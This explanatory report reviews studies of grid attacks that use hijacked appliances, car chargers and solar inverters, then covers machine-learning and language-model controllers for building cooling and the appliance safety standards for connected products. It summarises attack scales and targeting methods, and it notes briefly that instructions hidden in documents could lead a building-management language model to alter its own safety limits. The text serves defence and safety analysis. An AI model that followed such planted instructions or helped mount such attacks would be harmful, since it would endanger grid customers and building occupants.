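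Power lines can fail even when total supply is sufficient. Electricity divides among the available lines according to the laws of physics, and an overloaded line heats up and sags. If a relay disconnects that line, its current moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. Engineers call this a cascading failure.

### The Princeton simulations

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated what an intruder could do with a large number of hijacked high-wattage appliances. The three Princeton researchers used separate models for frequency and line failures, because they knew of no detailed model of a large real grid that academics could use to study frequency.

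The frequency model roughly approximated the grid in western North America, with nine nodes (the points where lines meet), three generators and 315 megawatts of demand. In the simulation, a sudden increase in demand of about 30% made all the generators disconnect within ten seconds. To cause that increase, an intruder would need to switch on about 90,000 air conditioners of 1 kilowatt each, or 18,000 water heaters of 5 kilowatts each.

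Soltan and colleagues simulated line failures using data on the Polish grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008. In the 2008 version, switching on 210,000 air conditioners raised demand by 1%, and the resulting cascade disconnected 263 lines and cut off 86% of demand. Raising demand in some places and lowering it in others did almost as much damage with about 80,000 devices. In the 2004 version, a 1% increase disconnected one line and no customers, and a 10% increase cut off 46% of demand. Soltan and colleagues suggest that the 2008 grid failed more easily because more of its lines were already close to capacity.

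Such an intruder would need no inside knowledge of the grid and could try again another day. The operator would see total demand jump but could not easily tell which houses caused it.

Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully modelled existing controls such as load shedding, so the cascades may be worst cases. They also noted that air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes them poorly suited to causing a sudden jump in demand, though water heaters have no such delay.

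### The same attacks with the protections included

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, tried similar attacks on a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes and about 82 gigawatts of demand. The operator did not let them name the grid. Their model included automatic load shedding and the relays that protect generators and lines.

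| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% increase | 822,000 | Frequency fell to 59.875 Hz and no protection acted |
| 10% increase | 8.2 million | Relays shed 5% of the load and no further lines overloaded |
| 30% increase | About 24 million | Relays shed up to 25% of the load and regions ran at different frequencies |
| 30% decrease | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnected and frequency returned to nearly 60 Hz |

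None of these attacks blacked out the whole grid, but the partial cuts would still be serious. Shedding 5% of this grid's load would cut off about 4 gigawatts, enough for two million homes at 2 kilowatts each.

Load shedding explains much of the difference between the two studies. Huang and colleagues raised demand by 15% in the nine-node model that the Princeton team had used. Without load shedding, all three generators disconnected and the grid went dark. With it, the relays cut off 15% of the load and the generators kept running.

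The studies also treated overloaded lines differently. The Princeton team removed a line as soon as its power exceeded its rated capacity. Real relays trip after a delay, which is longer for smaller overloads. In the formula that Huang and colleagues used, a relay trips only when a line carries more than twice its limit. The delay is about 3.7 seconds if the current is 10% above that threshold and 0.9 seconds if it is 50% above. The threshold is high, because a hot line can sag into a tree long before it reaches twice its limit. Huang and colleagues also assumed that relays would not disconnect the lines in their model that were already overloaded before the attack.

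Finally, the Polish grid may have had too little spare capacity. Huang and colleagues doubt that a grid meeting the N-1 criterion could collapse after a 1% increase in demand. Texas keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 megawatts. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that blackouts have started when operators wrongly believed their grid met the criterion, because a badly configured protective device had turned one fault into two.

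Their result for a repeated attack was less reassuring. They simulated an intruder who raises demand, waits for load shedding, then cuts demand by roughly twice as much. The frequency settled at about 61.7 Hz, just below the 61.8 Hz at which generators disconnect immediately. But in the same model, generators also disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 Hz, so they would have stayed connected only if operators or automatic controls had lowered the frequency in time.

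### Attacking the weakest places

Both studies model an attack spread across the whole grid. Cardenas later co-wrote a third study, *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022), about an intruder who chooses where to attack. MaDIoT stands for "manipulation of demand" through the Internet of Things, the usual name for connected devices.

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage varies by location. If demand jumps in an area where voltage is already hard to maintain, distant generators cannot make up the shortfall, because the long lines lose too much power. Ordinary load shedding cuts customers evenly across the grid, so most of the cuts fall outside that area. Voltage there can collapse, and the failure can spread.

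Shekari and colleagues tested this on a 39-node grid model based on New England, with 6.1 gigawatts of demand and 150,000 hijacked devices of 3 kilowatts each. When they switched on every device, the protections nearly always held, as Huang and colleagues had found. They then used public data, which some grid operators update every five minutes, to estimate which nodes were closest to voltage collapse, and switched on devices only there. This targeted attack blacked out the entire grid in up to 91% of attempts. Choosing nodes at random would rarely work, because only five or six of the 9,139 possible groups of three nodes were effective targets.

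The targeted attack needs only 35 megawatts, or 0.6% of demand, from roughly 11,500 devices at three nodes (about 3,850 at each). The model's ten generators supply about 600 megawatts each on average, and a grid that can lose one of them ought to withstand 35 megawatts of added demand at almost any three nodes. The 91% may therefore partly reflect a test grid that ran unusually close to its limits. The Polish results raised a similar doubt.

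Shekari and colleagues then changed the settings so that the relays shed load first where the voltage was falling fastest. This made the targeted attack much less successful in the same model. The new settings also handled a set of natural faults, though the researchers want more testing before anyone relies on them.

These three studies support the defenders of older protections, but only for attacks that resemble a large accident. Load shedding was designed for failed power stations, and it limited such attacks even though its designers had not considered them. An intruder who studies how the relays distribute the cuts can look for the disturbance they handle worst.

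### Half a million car chargers

Grid operators increasingly want to control appliances. German network operators can order chargers, heat pumps and home batteries to draw less power when local cables are overloaded. The encrypted orders pass through a gateway attached to the customer's smart meter. Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure*, found that an intruder on the network between operator and gateway could delay an order without reading or changing it. In six laboratory trials, three with each of two communication methods, the equipment obeyed orders that arrived almost 48 hours late.

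A command that would have helped on Monday evening may do harm on Wednesday because the grid is in a different state. When an attack uses such a command, nothing has been forged, and the charger, gateway and encryption all work as specified. Leveson's argument that accidents can happen without any component failing applies to these attacks too.

Stoll and colleagues also estimated how many chargers an intruder would need. A home charger that draws 11 kilowatts must still get 4.2 kilowatts under such an order, so each order changes demand by 6.8 kilowatts. Continental Europe's fast reserve for 2026 is 3.45 gigawatts, and dividing that by 6.8 kilowatts gives about 507,000 chargers.

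Exhausting the reserve would not necessarily cut off anyone's power. Load shedding in continental Europe starts at 49 Hz. Citing an earlier study, Stoll and colleagues say that a drop to that frequency requires 2 to 3.5 times the reserve, which is 6.9 to 12.1 gigawatts, or 1 million to 1.8 million chargers.

Germany had about 2.17 million battery cars in April 2026. If there are 0.68 home chargers per car and 80% of them run at once, 1.18 million are available, enough for the lower figure but not the upper one. The 80% is an extreme case from a simulation of 150 chargers that all respond to the same low electricity price. If only 20% were running, their combined change would be about 2 gigawatts, well within the reserve. Stoll and colleagues expect 17.6 to 21.6 million chargers to be available by 2045 if 80% run at once.

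The intruder would also have to collect all these orders within 48 hours and release them together. This looks very difficult today, because operators send the orders mainly to relieve local congestion and Germany has more than 1,100 registered metering companies. Larger equipment would be a better target. Stoll and colleagues count about 121,600 power producers above 100 kilowatts on Germany's lower-voltage networks, with an average capacity of 800 kilowatts. About 4,300 of them running at full output would match the reserve.

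An intruder in a charger maker's servers could tell chargers to start without waiting. About 314,000 chargers going from zero to 11 kilowatts each would add a load equal to the reserve, if that many cars were plugged in but not yet charging.

### Great Britain and Sweden

A smaller grid's reserves are easier to exhaust. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) simulates sudden increases in load near London, using a model with about 40 gigawatts of demand that Great Britain's system operator has published. An extra 900 megawatts brought the frequency down to 49.5 Hz, the legal limit, and 1,027 megawatts brought it down to 48.8 Hz, where load shedding starts. About 147,000 home chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each would add enough load to trigger shedding.

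An attack only 14% larger more than doubled the fall in frequency, presumably because the reserves had run out. An operator who saw the grid recover easily from a smaller attack could therefore badly underestimate the effect of a slightly larger one. Shedding 5% of the load stopped the fall.

With 500 megawatts of fast-acting batteries in the model, load shedding started only when the added demand reached 1,541 megawatts, about 500 megawatts more than without them. The batteries can respond quickly because electronics control them, and in many cases an outside company sends the commands over a network. An intruder who gained control of the batteries could use them to make an attack worse.

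The simulations can be compared with a real event in Sweden. In April 2023, a maintenance failure removed 2,130 megawatts of generation, including two nuclear reactors. The frequency fell to 49.3 Hz, and reserves restored it without load shedding, according to *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025). The paper cites an estimate that Sweden had 1,747 megawatts of controllable equipment in 2025, including heat pumps, chargers and large batteries. By that estimate, an intruder who switched all of it once would have caused a smaller imbalance than the 2023 failure.

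Myrén and colleagues nevertheless consider such attacks a significant threat. One reason is that an intruder can reverse the disturbance, whereas a failed reactor stays off. The reserves respond with a delay, so an intruder can raise demand, wait until the extra supply arrives, and then cut demand. In the paper's simulations, swinging demand 8% above normal and then 8% below it pushed the frequency as high as 51.11 Hz. Repeatedly raising demand by 8% and returning it to normal pushed the frequency no higher than 50.48 Hz.

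A past accident is poor evidence of how a grid would respond to a disturbance that swings back and forth. But these simulations used the same nine-node model as the Princeton study, scaled to Sweden. The model recovers in about 12 seconds, while the real grid takes about 30. It also leaves out protective relays, an omission that Huang and colleagues had shown can matter a lot.

The amount of controllable equipment is growing quickly. The estimate for Sweden rises to 8,000 megawatts by 2030, against a forecast demand of 25,800. Hydrogen plants, which have operators on site, would account for more than half of the 8,000 megawatts, and heat pumps and car charging for 1,800.

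### Solar panels that switch off

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts for the grid. Switching an inverter off removes supply, which affects the grid's frequency in the same way as adding demand. Off is the safe state for a single inverter, and an electrician working on the roof depends on it. But if 690,000 home inverters supplying 5 kilowatts each switched off together, the loss would use up Europe's 3.45-gigawatt reserve. This could happen only during the day, when the panels are producing power.

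Warnings about inverters became more frequent in 2026. In September the Swiss National Test Institute for Cybersecurity reported weaknesses in private solar systems (Schurter, 2026, *Die unterschätzte Blackout-Gefahr durch unsichere Solaranlagen*). A week after the attack on French supermarkets, European experts described three ways intruders could exploit connected inverters (Boero, 2026, *Des pirates pourraient éteindre des milliers de panneaux solaires à distance*). In November Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026) described a Danish report that found small private systems especially exposed. The subject had drawn attention after an attack on Poland's energy sector.

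A flaw in one maker's inverter doesn't show that an intruder could control enough inverters at once, but such flaws appear to be widespread. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have disclosed flaws in inverters from several makers, and that a large share of these flaws were rated high or critical in severity.

### Possible defences

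Part of the defence can be built into the appliance. If every charger waited a random time of up to ten minutes before obeying a remote order, a 3.45-gigawatt jump would become a rise of about 6 megawatts a second, which would give slower reserves time to start. Like the timer relay on a water pump, the delay would have to be something remote software could not change. But a charger with this delay could no longer help the grid in an emergency, when operators want a response within a second or two.

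*Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2019) also proposes running generators so that a sudden change in demand overloads no lines, or so that grid operators can clear the overloads quickly. Running generators away from their cheapest settings adds a daily cost, even if no attack ever happens.

Load shedding must also be protected from the intruder. Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks*, point out that frequency control and load shedding depend on communication networks. Some relays measure the frequency at their own substation and act alone, which makes them much harder to disable remotely. Others depend on data from a control centre, and an intruder with access to that centre could disable the protection before starting the attack.

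### What has actually happened

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed an attack that used household appliances to destabilise a grid. Intruders who have cut off electricity went through the power companies' own systems. In December 2015, intruders entered the controls of three Ukrainian distribution companies, disconnected 30 substations and left about 225,000 customers without power, as Huang and colleagues recount. That attack needed far fewer compromised machines than any of the simulated ones, which may partly explain why nobody has tried using appliances.

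The October attack on French supermarkets may be the closest real example, although it apparently targeted the food. If each of the 700 stores had 40 cabinets with 3-kilowatt defrost heaters, the intruders switched on about 84 megawatts of heaters, minus the power the idle compressors would have used. That is only about 2.4% of Europe's fast reserve, and the heaters probably didn't all start in the same second.

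## Learned controllers for building cooling, with conventional safety limits kept in place

An intruder chose the settings in the supermarket attacks and the simulated grid attacks. Some owners of large buildings now let machine-learning software choose them, mainly to save electricity. The best-documented cases are in cooling, where engineers ran the software on top of the existing controls and kept the safety limits.

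### The choices in a chilled-water plant

Many large buildings are cooled with water. Pumps send water at about 7 °C through coils, fans blow room air over the coils, and the water returns warmer. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, moves that heat into a second loop of water. The second loop runs to outdoor cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. In cold weather the towers can often provide all the cooling with the chiller's compressor off.

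Such a plant may have several chillers, towers and pumps, so running it means choosing how many of each to use and at which setpoints. The choices interact. Colder water from the towers takes more fan power but lets the chillers use less, and the best balance changes with the weather and the number of people in the building. Most plants make these choices by following a fixed set of rules called the sequence of operations.

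Warm, humid air in an office is mostly uncomfortable, but in a data centre the servers can overheat. Water that freezes inside a chiller can burst its tubes, and frequent starts wear out the compressor motor. Chillers normally have their own low-temperature cut-outs and high-pressure switches, which act regardless of the setpoint.

### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

Google's first system only gave advice, and operators decided whether to follow it. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, trained on the data centres' sensor records. One group of networks predicted energy use. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not take the plant past its limits.

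The 40% refers to cooling energy, which is a small part of a data centre's total. Evans and Gao equate it to a 15% cut in overhead, which is all the energy that doesn't reach the computers. If the overhead was 12 units for every 100 that the computers used, the saving was 1.8 units in 112, or 1.6% of the total. As evidence, they showed a graph of one typical day. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the claim drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

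Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Google therefore let the software control the cooling directly from late 2017, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors, chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use and sent them to the plant. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The hazards in the table are inferred from how each mechanism works.

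| Published mechanism | Hazard it works against |
|---|---|
| Two checks, one in the cloud against the operators' limits and one by the local control system against its own | A command that would overheat servers or push equipment outside its range |
| Continuous monitoring | Temperature or pressure passing a limit after a command that looked safe |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | The plant staying beyond a limit |
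| Smooth transfer of control | Sudden changes in flow or temperature during a switch |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | The plant running on old commands after a lost connection |
| Estimates of uncertainty | Poor choices in conditions that the training data barely cover |
| Conventional rules as a backup | Loss of cooling when the AI stops |
| Human override | Problems that no limit covers, if someone notices them |

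The fallback suits a machine that is unsafe to switch off, because the old rules take over and keep the cooling running when the AI loses control. The local check is also valuable, since a faulty program in the cloud cannot bypass it. But the local system presumably reads the same sensors as the AI, so the check is probably not strictly independent protection.

Gamble and Gao report that efficiency was 12% higher at launch than before AI control and about 30% higher after nine months, even though Google deliberately restricted the software to a narrow operating range. These figures compare the plants with their own past performance, so milder weather or better maintenance could account for part of the gain. According to VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018), a Google operator said in the company's announcement that automation allowed more frequent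 adjustments "while making fewer mistakes".

A separate Google team worked on the server floor, where fans and water valves control the air around the machines. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues describe software that learned how the room responded by trying random settings for three hours. They kept each fan and valve within a range known to be safe and limited how much its setting could change every 30 seconds, because large changes may wear out the hardware. The software regulated the median reading of each local group of sensors, so one failed sensor could not distort the value it used.

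With temperature and pressure on target, the model trained on the three hours of experiments ran the cooling at about 7% lower cost than the one trained on a week of ordinary records. The records contained 56 times as much data, but the old controllers had kept conditions so steady that the data held little information about the effects of other settings.

### Two buildings and 83 limits

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of a live trial. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its own actions. The trial covered a university's chiller plant and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Trane, a maker of building controls, supplied the management system and the conventional rules.

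Every five minutes, the software worked through the same steps:

1. It read 50 measurements and generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as the number of chillers running and the temperature of their water. Every combination had to satisfy 59 fixed limits, so the software could not break these.
2. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and 24 other quantities, such as water temperatures, over the next 15 minutes.
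3. The software discarded any combination likely to push one of those quantities past its limit. To be cautious, it added the networks' disagreement, measured as a standard deviation, to the average prediction. With a limit of 45 °F, an average of 44.6 and a disagreement of 0.5, it would reject the combination.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best energy score, marked down for disagreement. One time in twenty it tried a promising but uncertain one, to learn more.
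5. The building's own system checked the choice and could change it before passing it on.

The 24 predicted limits are enforced much less strictly than the 59 fixed ones. If the networks' disagreement accurately measured their errors, and those errors followed a bell curve, a combination that only just passed step 3 would still break the limit about one time in six. Luo and colleagues accepted some violations, and they report that over the trial the learned controller kept within the predicted limits about as often as the conventional rules did.

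If no combination remained, or the software broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, the conventional rules resumed control. Staff could also switch the software off at any time, and an operator had to turn a switch by hand to give it control again.

The team alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They discarded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the 9% saving was at the university and describes the work as two live experiments, not a lasting rollout.

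The saving against an ordinary plant might be larger than the trials' figures, because the engineers had tuned the conventional rules beforehand. But a full year in a hot climate might save less, because the trials ran as summer or winter gave way to milder weather, and the software did best when it was cool and demand was low.

The daily alternation also tested the fallback. The conventional rules took over and ran each plant successfully about 45 times, though in planned handovers, not emergencies. In permanent use, the fallback might run a few times a year, and nobody would know whether it still suited the plant after its equipment changed.

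### Newer controllers and language models

Published work from 2025 and 2026 includes a few live systems and many simulations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 report of 14–21% energy savings in a working data centre, where the software learned from stored records instead of by experiment. The Japanese companies NTT Data and Daikin planned to start a trial in July 2026 of a system that predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. In an announcement reported in The Datatech Times' *Schneider Electric* (2026), the company claims savings of up to 22% in buildings.

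Researchers sometimes publish how often these controllers break limits. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) compares a learned controller with fixed rules for an Australian university's chillers. The learned controller produced about 10% more cooling per unit of electricity, but it also let chillers fall below their minimum load more often. These drops were brief and happened when little cooling was needed. Running below minimum load can make some large compressors unstable, so the energy figures alone would leave out a possible drawback.

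Engineers can discourage such violations by penalising them during training, or they can correct each command before it reaches the machine. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a data-centre study in which correcting commands, combined with training the software to imitate an existing controller, reduced overheating violations far more than penalties did. This supports keeping the limits outside the learned controller.

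Researchers began applying language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to building controls more recently. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026. They found four pilot studies, no sustained operational use and nothing they considered ready for industry to adopt. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation. A hospital chiller project was reported as a field study but tested its controller in a simulation matched to the plant.

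The exception is a trial in a real office, where a language model set the temperatures for about seven and a half weeks, with people involved in the control loop. *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial cut energy use by 47.9% and dissatisfaction with comfort by 26.3%. That is impressive for a single office, but the worst likely outcome was temporary discomfort, so the trial was a weak test of safety.

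None of the control prototypes in the review had a formal layer of limits between the language model's output and the equipment. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that instructions to the model cannot enforce limits on their own, and recommend fixed limits and a fallback controller that work without the model. The studies most often used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far less capable than current models, so the results are poor evidence of how well a language model would choose setpoints today. The recommendation still applies, because a more capable model still doesn't provide an independent check on its own output.

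Bhatt and colleagues' own controller, tested on a simulated five-zone office, does check each answer. Heating setpoints must lie between 12 and 23.25 °C and cooling setpoints between 23.25 and 30 °C, and simple rules take over when an answer is invalid. Because the ranges meet at 23.25 °C, the heating target can never be above the cooling target, which would make the two systems work against each other. The ranges help protect the pipes from freezing, but they would also allow an occupied office to cool to 12 °C in winter.

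### Limits that are missing, wrong or slow to matter

Conventional safety limits restrict the harm a learned controller can do, provided that they are correct, cover every hazard and cannot be changed or bypassed by the controller. The trial by Luo and colleagues shows how hard the first two conditions are to meet.

Building managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never needed to list every condition that made one bad. Some limits were too tight, and both controllers broke them. Others conflicted and left the software with no permitted action. The team noticed these mistakes because the software stopped or made visibly poor choices, and the corrections they describe mostly relaxed limits or removed conflicts. A missing limit would cause neither symptom. The software would operate in conditions the limit should have ruled out, and the energy figures might even improve.

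A missing safety limit can go unnoticed under conventional rules because they never bring the plant near the point where it would be needed. At one of Luo's sites, the conventional rules held the tower water at a fixed target, while the learned controller usually chose a lower one. A Google operator praised the company's direct-control system for making "colder than normal water" in winter. Some chillers work badly when their tower water is too cold, because the refrigerant needs a certain pressure difference to circulate properly. A plant that has run at one target for twenty years has no operating history at the new one.

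Sensor errors are harder to notice. At one of Luo's sites, water in the main pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), but a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main pipe's sensor. The learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F, and the main pipe's sensor then read exactly 45 °F. This saved energy, and it kept the water within the limit if the main pipe's sensor was accurate. If that sensor was the faulty one, the water was 2 °F too warm and every check still passed.

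Sensor errors matter more with an energy-saving controller, because the cheapest setting often lies at a limit. Lazic and colleagues' stated goal is to run close to the upper limits without exceeding them. A rule that keeps the water 3 °F below the limit can tolerate an unnoticed 2 °F sensor error. Luo's ten networks offer little protection against such errors, since they all learned from the same sensors and could make the same mistake.

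Most limits apply to one moment or a few hours, so they do little to control wear that builds up over years. To protect the chillers, Luo and colleagues allowed each to start and stop no more than once every two hours. That still permits 12 starts a day, or about 4,400 a year, compared with 365 for a chiller that starts once each morning. Their software could not choose to start chillers that often, because the team's own rules set how many ran. But the software's objective counted only energy, and a three-month trial is too short to show whether a motor will fail five years early. A yearly cap on starts, enforced by the chiller's own controller, would limit this wear more directly.

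The last condition, reach, matters more as controllers gain wider access. The software in Luo's trial could send only 12 settings. A language model that reads manuals and work orders and has general access to a building's management system could change the limits themselves, if the system stores them where the model can write. Neubauer and colleagues warn that somebody could hide instructions in a document the model reads. A limit set inside the chiller, or a cut-out on its pipework, would still work, for the same reason that a relief valve still works when intruders control a plant's network.

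### Who reports the results

Most of the live results come from companies with an interest in them. Google published the 2016 and 2018 claims about its own data centres, and employees of DeepMind, Google and Trane wrote the 2022 paper. That paper describes their difficulties candidly, which makes it more useful than an announcement that reports only savings.

These accounts describe no overheated servers or damaged chillers, which is mild evidence that the limits worked. But in Luo's trial, the one trial with published dates, the learned controller ran for about 2,200 hours across both sites. By the 3/T formula, that many hours without a dangerous failure would show only that such failures happen less than about once a month. Google's data centres must have accumulated far more hours, but Google has not published how often the local check rejected a command or the fallback took over. Those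 counts would show how many of the software's mistakes the old limits stopped.

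## How appliance and machinery rules have been extended to connected products

The engineers of a large cooling plant can set their own limits on the software that runs it, but someone who buys a connected oven usually has to rely on the maker and the rules the maker had to follow. Standards committees and lawmakers have spent years revising those rules. One early concern was heating appliances that start with nobody in the room.

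### Ovens that came on at night

June sold a countertop oven that owners could preheat from a phone or through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In 2019 at least three owners reported that their ovens had come on during the night. One owner had roasted potatoes at about 5 p.m. and left them inside to cool. According to Techdirt's *Rogue 'Smart' Ovens*, the oven turned on at 1:20 a.m. and ran at 425 °F (218 °C) for four hours and 32 minutes. Mic's *Some ovens randomly heated up in the night* describes another that broiled at 400 °F (204 °C) for at least four hours while its owner slept. A third owner woke to a phone notification that the oven had finished preheating.

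June's chief executive, Matt Van Horn, blamed user errors, such as accidental button taps or Alexa commands, according to Engadget's *June promises to fix smart ovens that are preheating accidentally* (2019). The company promised an update that would let owners turn off remote preheating. In a statement quoted in The Spoon's *June to Release Software Update to Prevent Accidental Oven Preheating*, it also said its ovens had been on the market for four years.

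Three owners' reports can't establish the cause. If Van Horn was right, every part of the oven worked. It received a valid command, heated to the chosen temperature and held it. A thermal cut-out would not have opened, because it has to allow ordinary roasting at 425 °F. The hazard would have come from whatever was in or near the oven and from nobody being there to notice. The four years of sales were weak evidence about this hazard, because people had probably turned the oven on deliberately most of the time.

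Elliot Kaye, then a CPSC commissioner, had described much the same hazard a few months earlier in *A Framework of Safety for the Internet of Things* (Kaye and Midgett, 2019), using the example of a person who leaves a dishtowel on a stove and then turns the stove on while on the way home from work. Kaye and Midgett suggested that manufacturers require users to confirm such commands, and that the product reject the confirmation while its sensors detect unsafe conditions. Where a product needs a backup, they preferred physical safeguards to software ones.

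Kaye and Midgett also considered smart plugs, which switch whatever is plugged into them. A smart plug lets someone operate an old space heater remotely, although no laboratory tested the heater for that use. Neither manufacturer knows what the owner will use its product with. The framework expressed the two writers' views and was not binding.

CPSC's *Status Report on the Internet of Things (IoT) and Consumer Product Safety*, which its staff published in September 2019, lists gas grills and space heaters as products that could be hazardous if someone turned them on remotely. It also describes a software update that disables the temperature limit on a gas range, and owners who don't know that their product no longer gets updates. The staff already knew of updates that had created a safety risk, and they planned to develop a method for testing firmware changes, starting with two case studies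 of shared electric scooters.

The staff report also broadened the definition of hazardization. The commission's 2018 notice had tied it to changes in a product's operational code. The 2019 definition adds interference with data from the consumer, which the staff take to include "settings and preferences". The newer definition would better fit the 2026 supermarket freezer intrusion, in which the intruders apparently changed the settings but not the code.

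### Software as a part that can break

Appliance standards covered software long before they covered networks. Protective code may work in a laboratory test and fail three years later, when one memory cell goes bad. IEC 60730, the international standard for automatic controls such as thermostats and timers, approaches this problem by sorting control functions into three classes.

| Class | What depends on the function | Example |
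|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing to do with safety | Room thermostat, kitchen timer |
| B | Preventing an unsafe state of the appliance | Overheat limit, washing machine door lock |
| C | Preventing special hazards such as an explosion | Control that closes the gas valve when a burner's flame goes out |

A class A function needs no special measures. Class B software usually has to check the chip it runs on. An oven's controller might add up its stored program and compare the total with a figure saved at the factory to detect changed bits. It might also test its working memory by writing patterns of ones and zeros and reading them back, and check its clock against the mains supply, which in Europe completes a cycle every 20 milliseconds. An 8-megahertz clock should tick 160,000 times in that period. If the controller counts only 80,000, the clock is running at half speed and a 30-minute heating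 limit would last an hour. A separate timer, called a watchdog, restarts the chip if the program hangs. If a test fails, the controller turns off the heaters, which is the oven's safe state.

Class C functions need more protection because a single failure could cause an explosion. A gas burner control often has two processors that compare their results, so that a fault in one cannot hold the gas valve open.

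IEC 60335-1, the general appliance standard, has its own version of these rules in Annex R, which covers software that an appliance needs to pass the standard's tests. The annex has one list of faults that such software must handle, roughly equivalent to class B, and a stricter list roughly equivalent to class C. It also sets rules for how the maker specifies, writes and tests the program. India's edition has dropped the names "class B" and "class C" and revised the annex, according to a list of changes from the Bureau of Indian Standards.

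IEC's *Amendment 1* (2025) includes a requirement for appliances in which a door encloses a lamp that could injure a user's eyes or skin. Testers open the door and check that the light stays within limits. If an electronic circuit protects the user when the door is open, they repeat the test with seven kinds of fault in the circuit, one at a time, and then with electromagnetic interference. If the circuit runs a program, the program must also handle the faults in Annex R's general list. The standard thus extends single-fault testing from parts that testers can break by hand to parts inside a chip.

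All these measures treat software as a component that wears out or suffers interference, so they do little against an intruder. Someone who can replace the program can generally replace the saved total as well, and the new program will pass its self-tests while keeping the heater on.

### What the 2020 edition and the 2025 amendment added

IEC published the sixth edition of the appliance standard in September 2020. According to IEC's list of changes, the edition added external communication to Annex R and introduced Annex U, which covers unauthorised access and transmission failures when an appliance communicates over public networks.

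Clause 22.62 of IEC 60335-1 determines which appliances must meet Annex U. The testing company UL Solutions explains in *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U* that the rules cover appliances that receive software, or data that affects compliance with the standard, over a network such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A new program for a self-cleaning oven counts, as does a change to a washing machine's cycle. Software unrelated to safety also counts if the maker has not separated it from safety-related software.

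Annex U exempts appliances that only send out messages or monitoring data, and appliances that meet the standard's safety clauses without depending on software. A fan heater whose cut-outs keep it safe whatever its controller does could therefore have a phone app and still be exempt. The committee in effect accepted that a metal-disc cut-out works regardless of the appliance's software. The second exemption also gives makers a reason to keep such cut-outs, because they then don't have to prove that the appliance's cryptography is sound.

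A weakness of the exemption is that an oven with good cut-outs might not have to meet the rules on who may command it to heat. The standard's tests check whether the appliance itself becomes dangerous, and an oven that heats to 425 °F on command is behaving normally.

The amendment published on 30 October 2025 mostly updates references and test details, but it also defines terms that the 2020 text used loosely. It defines safety-related software as software that carries out safety functions, and communication software as software that enables remote communication through public networks. Software separation means that different software functions can interact only through defined data interfaces. Clause 22.62 now uses "software separation" instead of "separation".

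The definition allows a maker either to put the safety functions on their own microprocessor or to run everything on one microprocessor with separate routines, dedicated memory and error checking. The amendment describes partitioning, the technique behind the single-chip design, as a way to prevent "unintentional software execution or unintentional memory corruption". An accidental error in the Wi-Fi code should then not affect the heating code. Whether the partition also stops a deliberate attack depends on how well the maker built it. Neither design gives strictly independent protection if the safety functions share a sensor or a relay with the rest of the software.

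### One oven, from a lost connection to a forged command

Some built-in ovens with Wi-Fi have a self-cleaning cycle that burns off grease at nearly 500 °C. If software keeps the door locked until the oven cools, the oven depends on software for its safety and Annex U applies. Annex U may not apply if a mechanical latch and a thermal cut-out can keep the door locked for that time without software.

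Under Annex U, the safe operation of an appliance must not depend on remote communication. If the home's router fails, an oven started remotely therefore has to finish or stop by itself, using its own timer and temperature limit. The smart beds that kept their last setting during the Amazon outage would have done badly against this requirement, as would some building controls in Finland. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (2018) described how attackers there flooded the internet connection of residential heating systems, which restarted over and over and left residents without central heating in midwinter.

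If the owner's partner turns the oven off in the kitchen while the app is still sending commands, the oven stays off, because local controls must always take priority. This rule protects the person closest to the hazard, whether the remote command is a mistake or an attack.

A message can arrive damaged, so that "30 minutes" becomes "300 minutes". The software has to detect corrupted or incomplete data and reject it. An ordinary checksum is enough here because the error is random.

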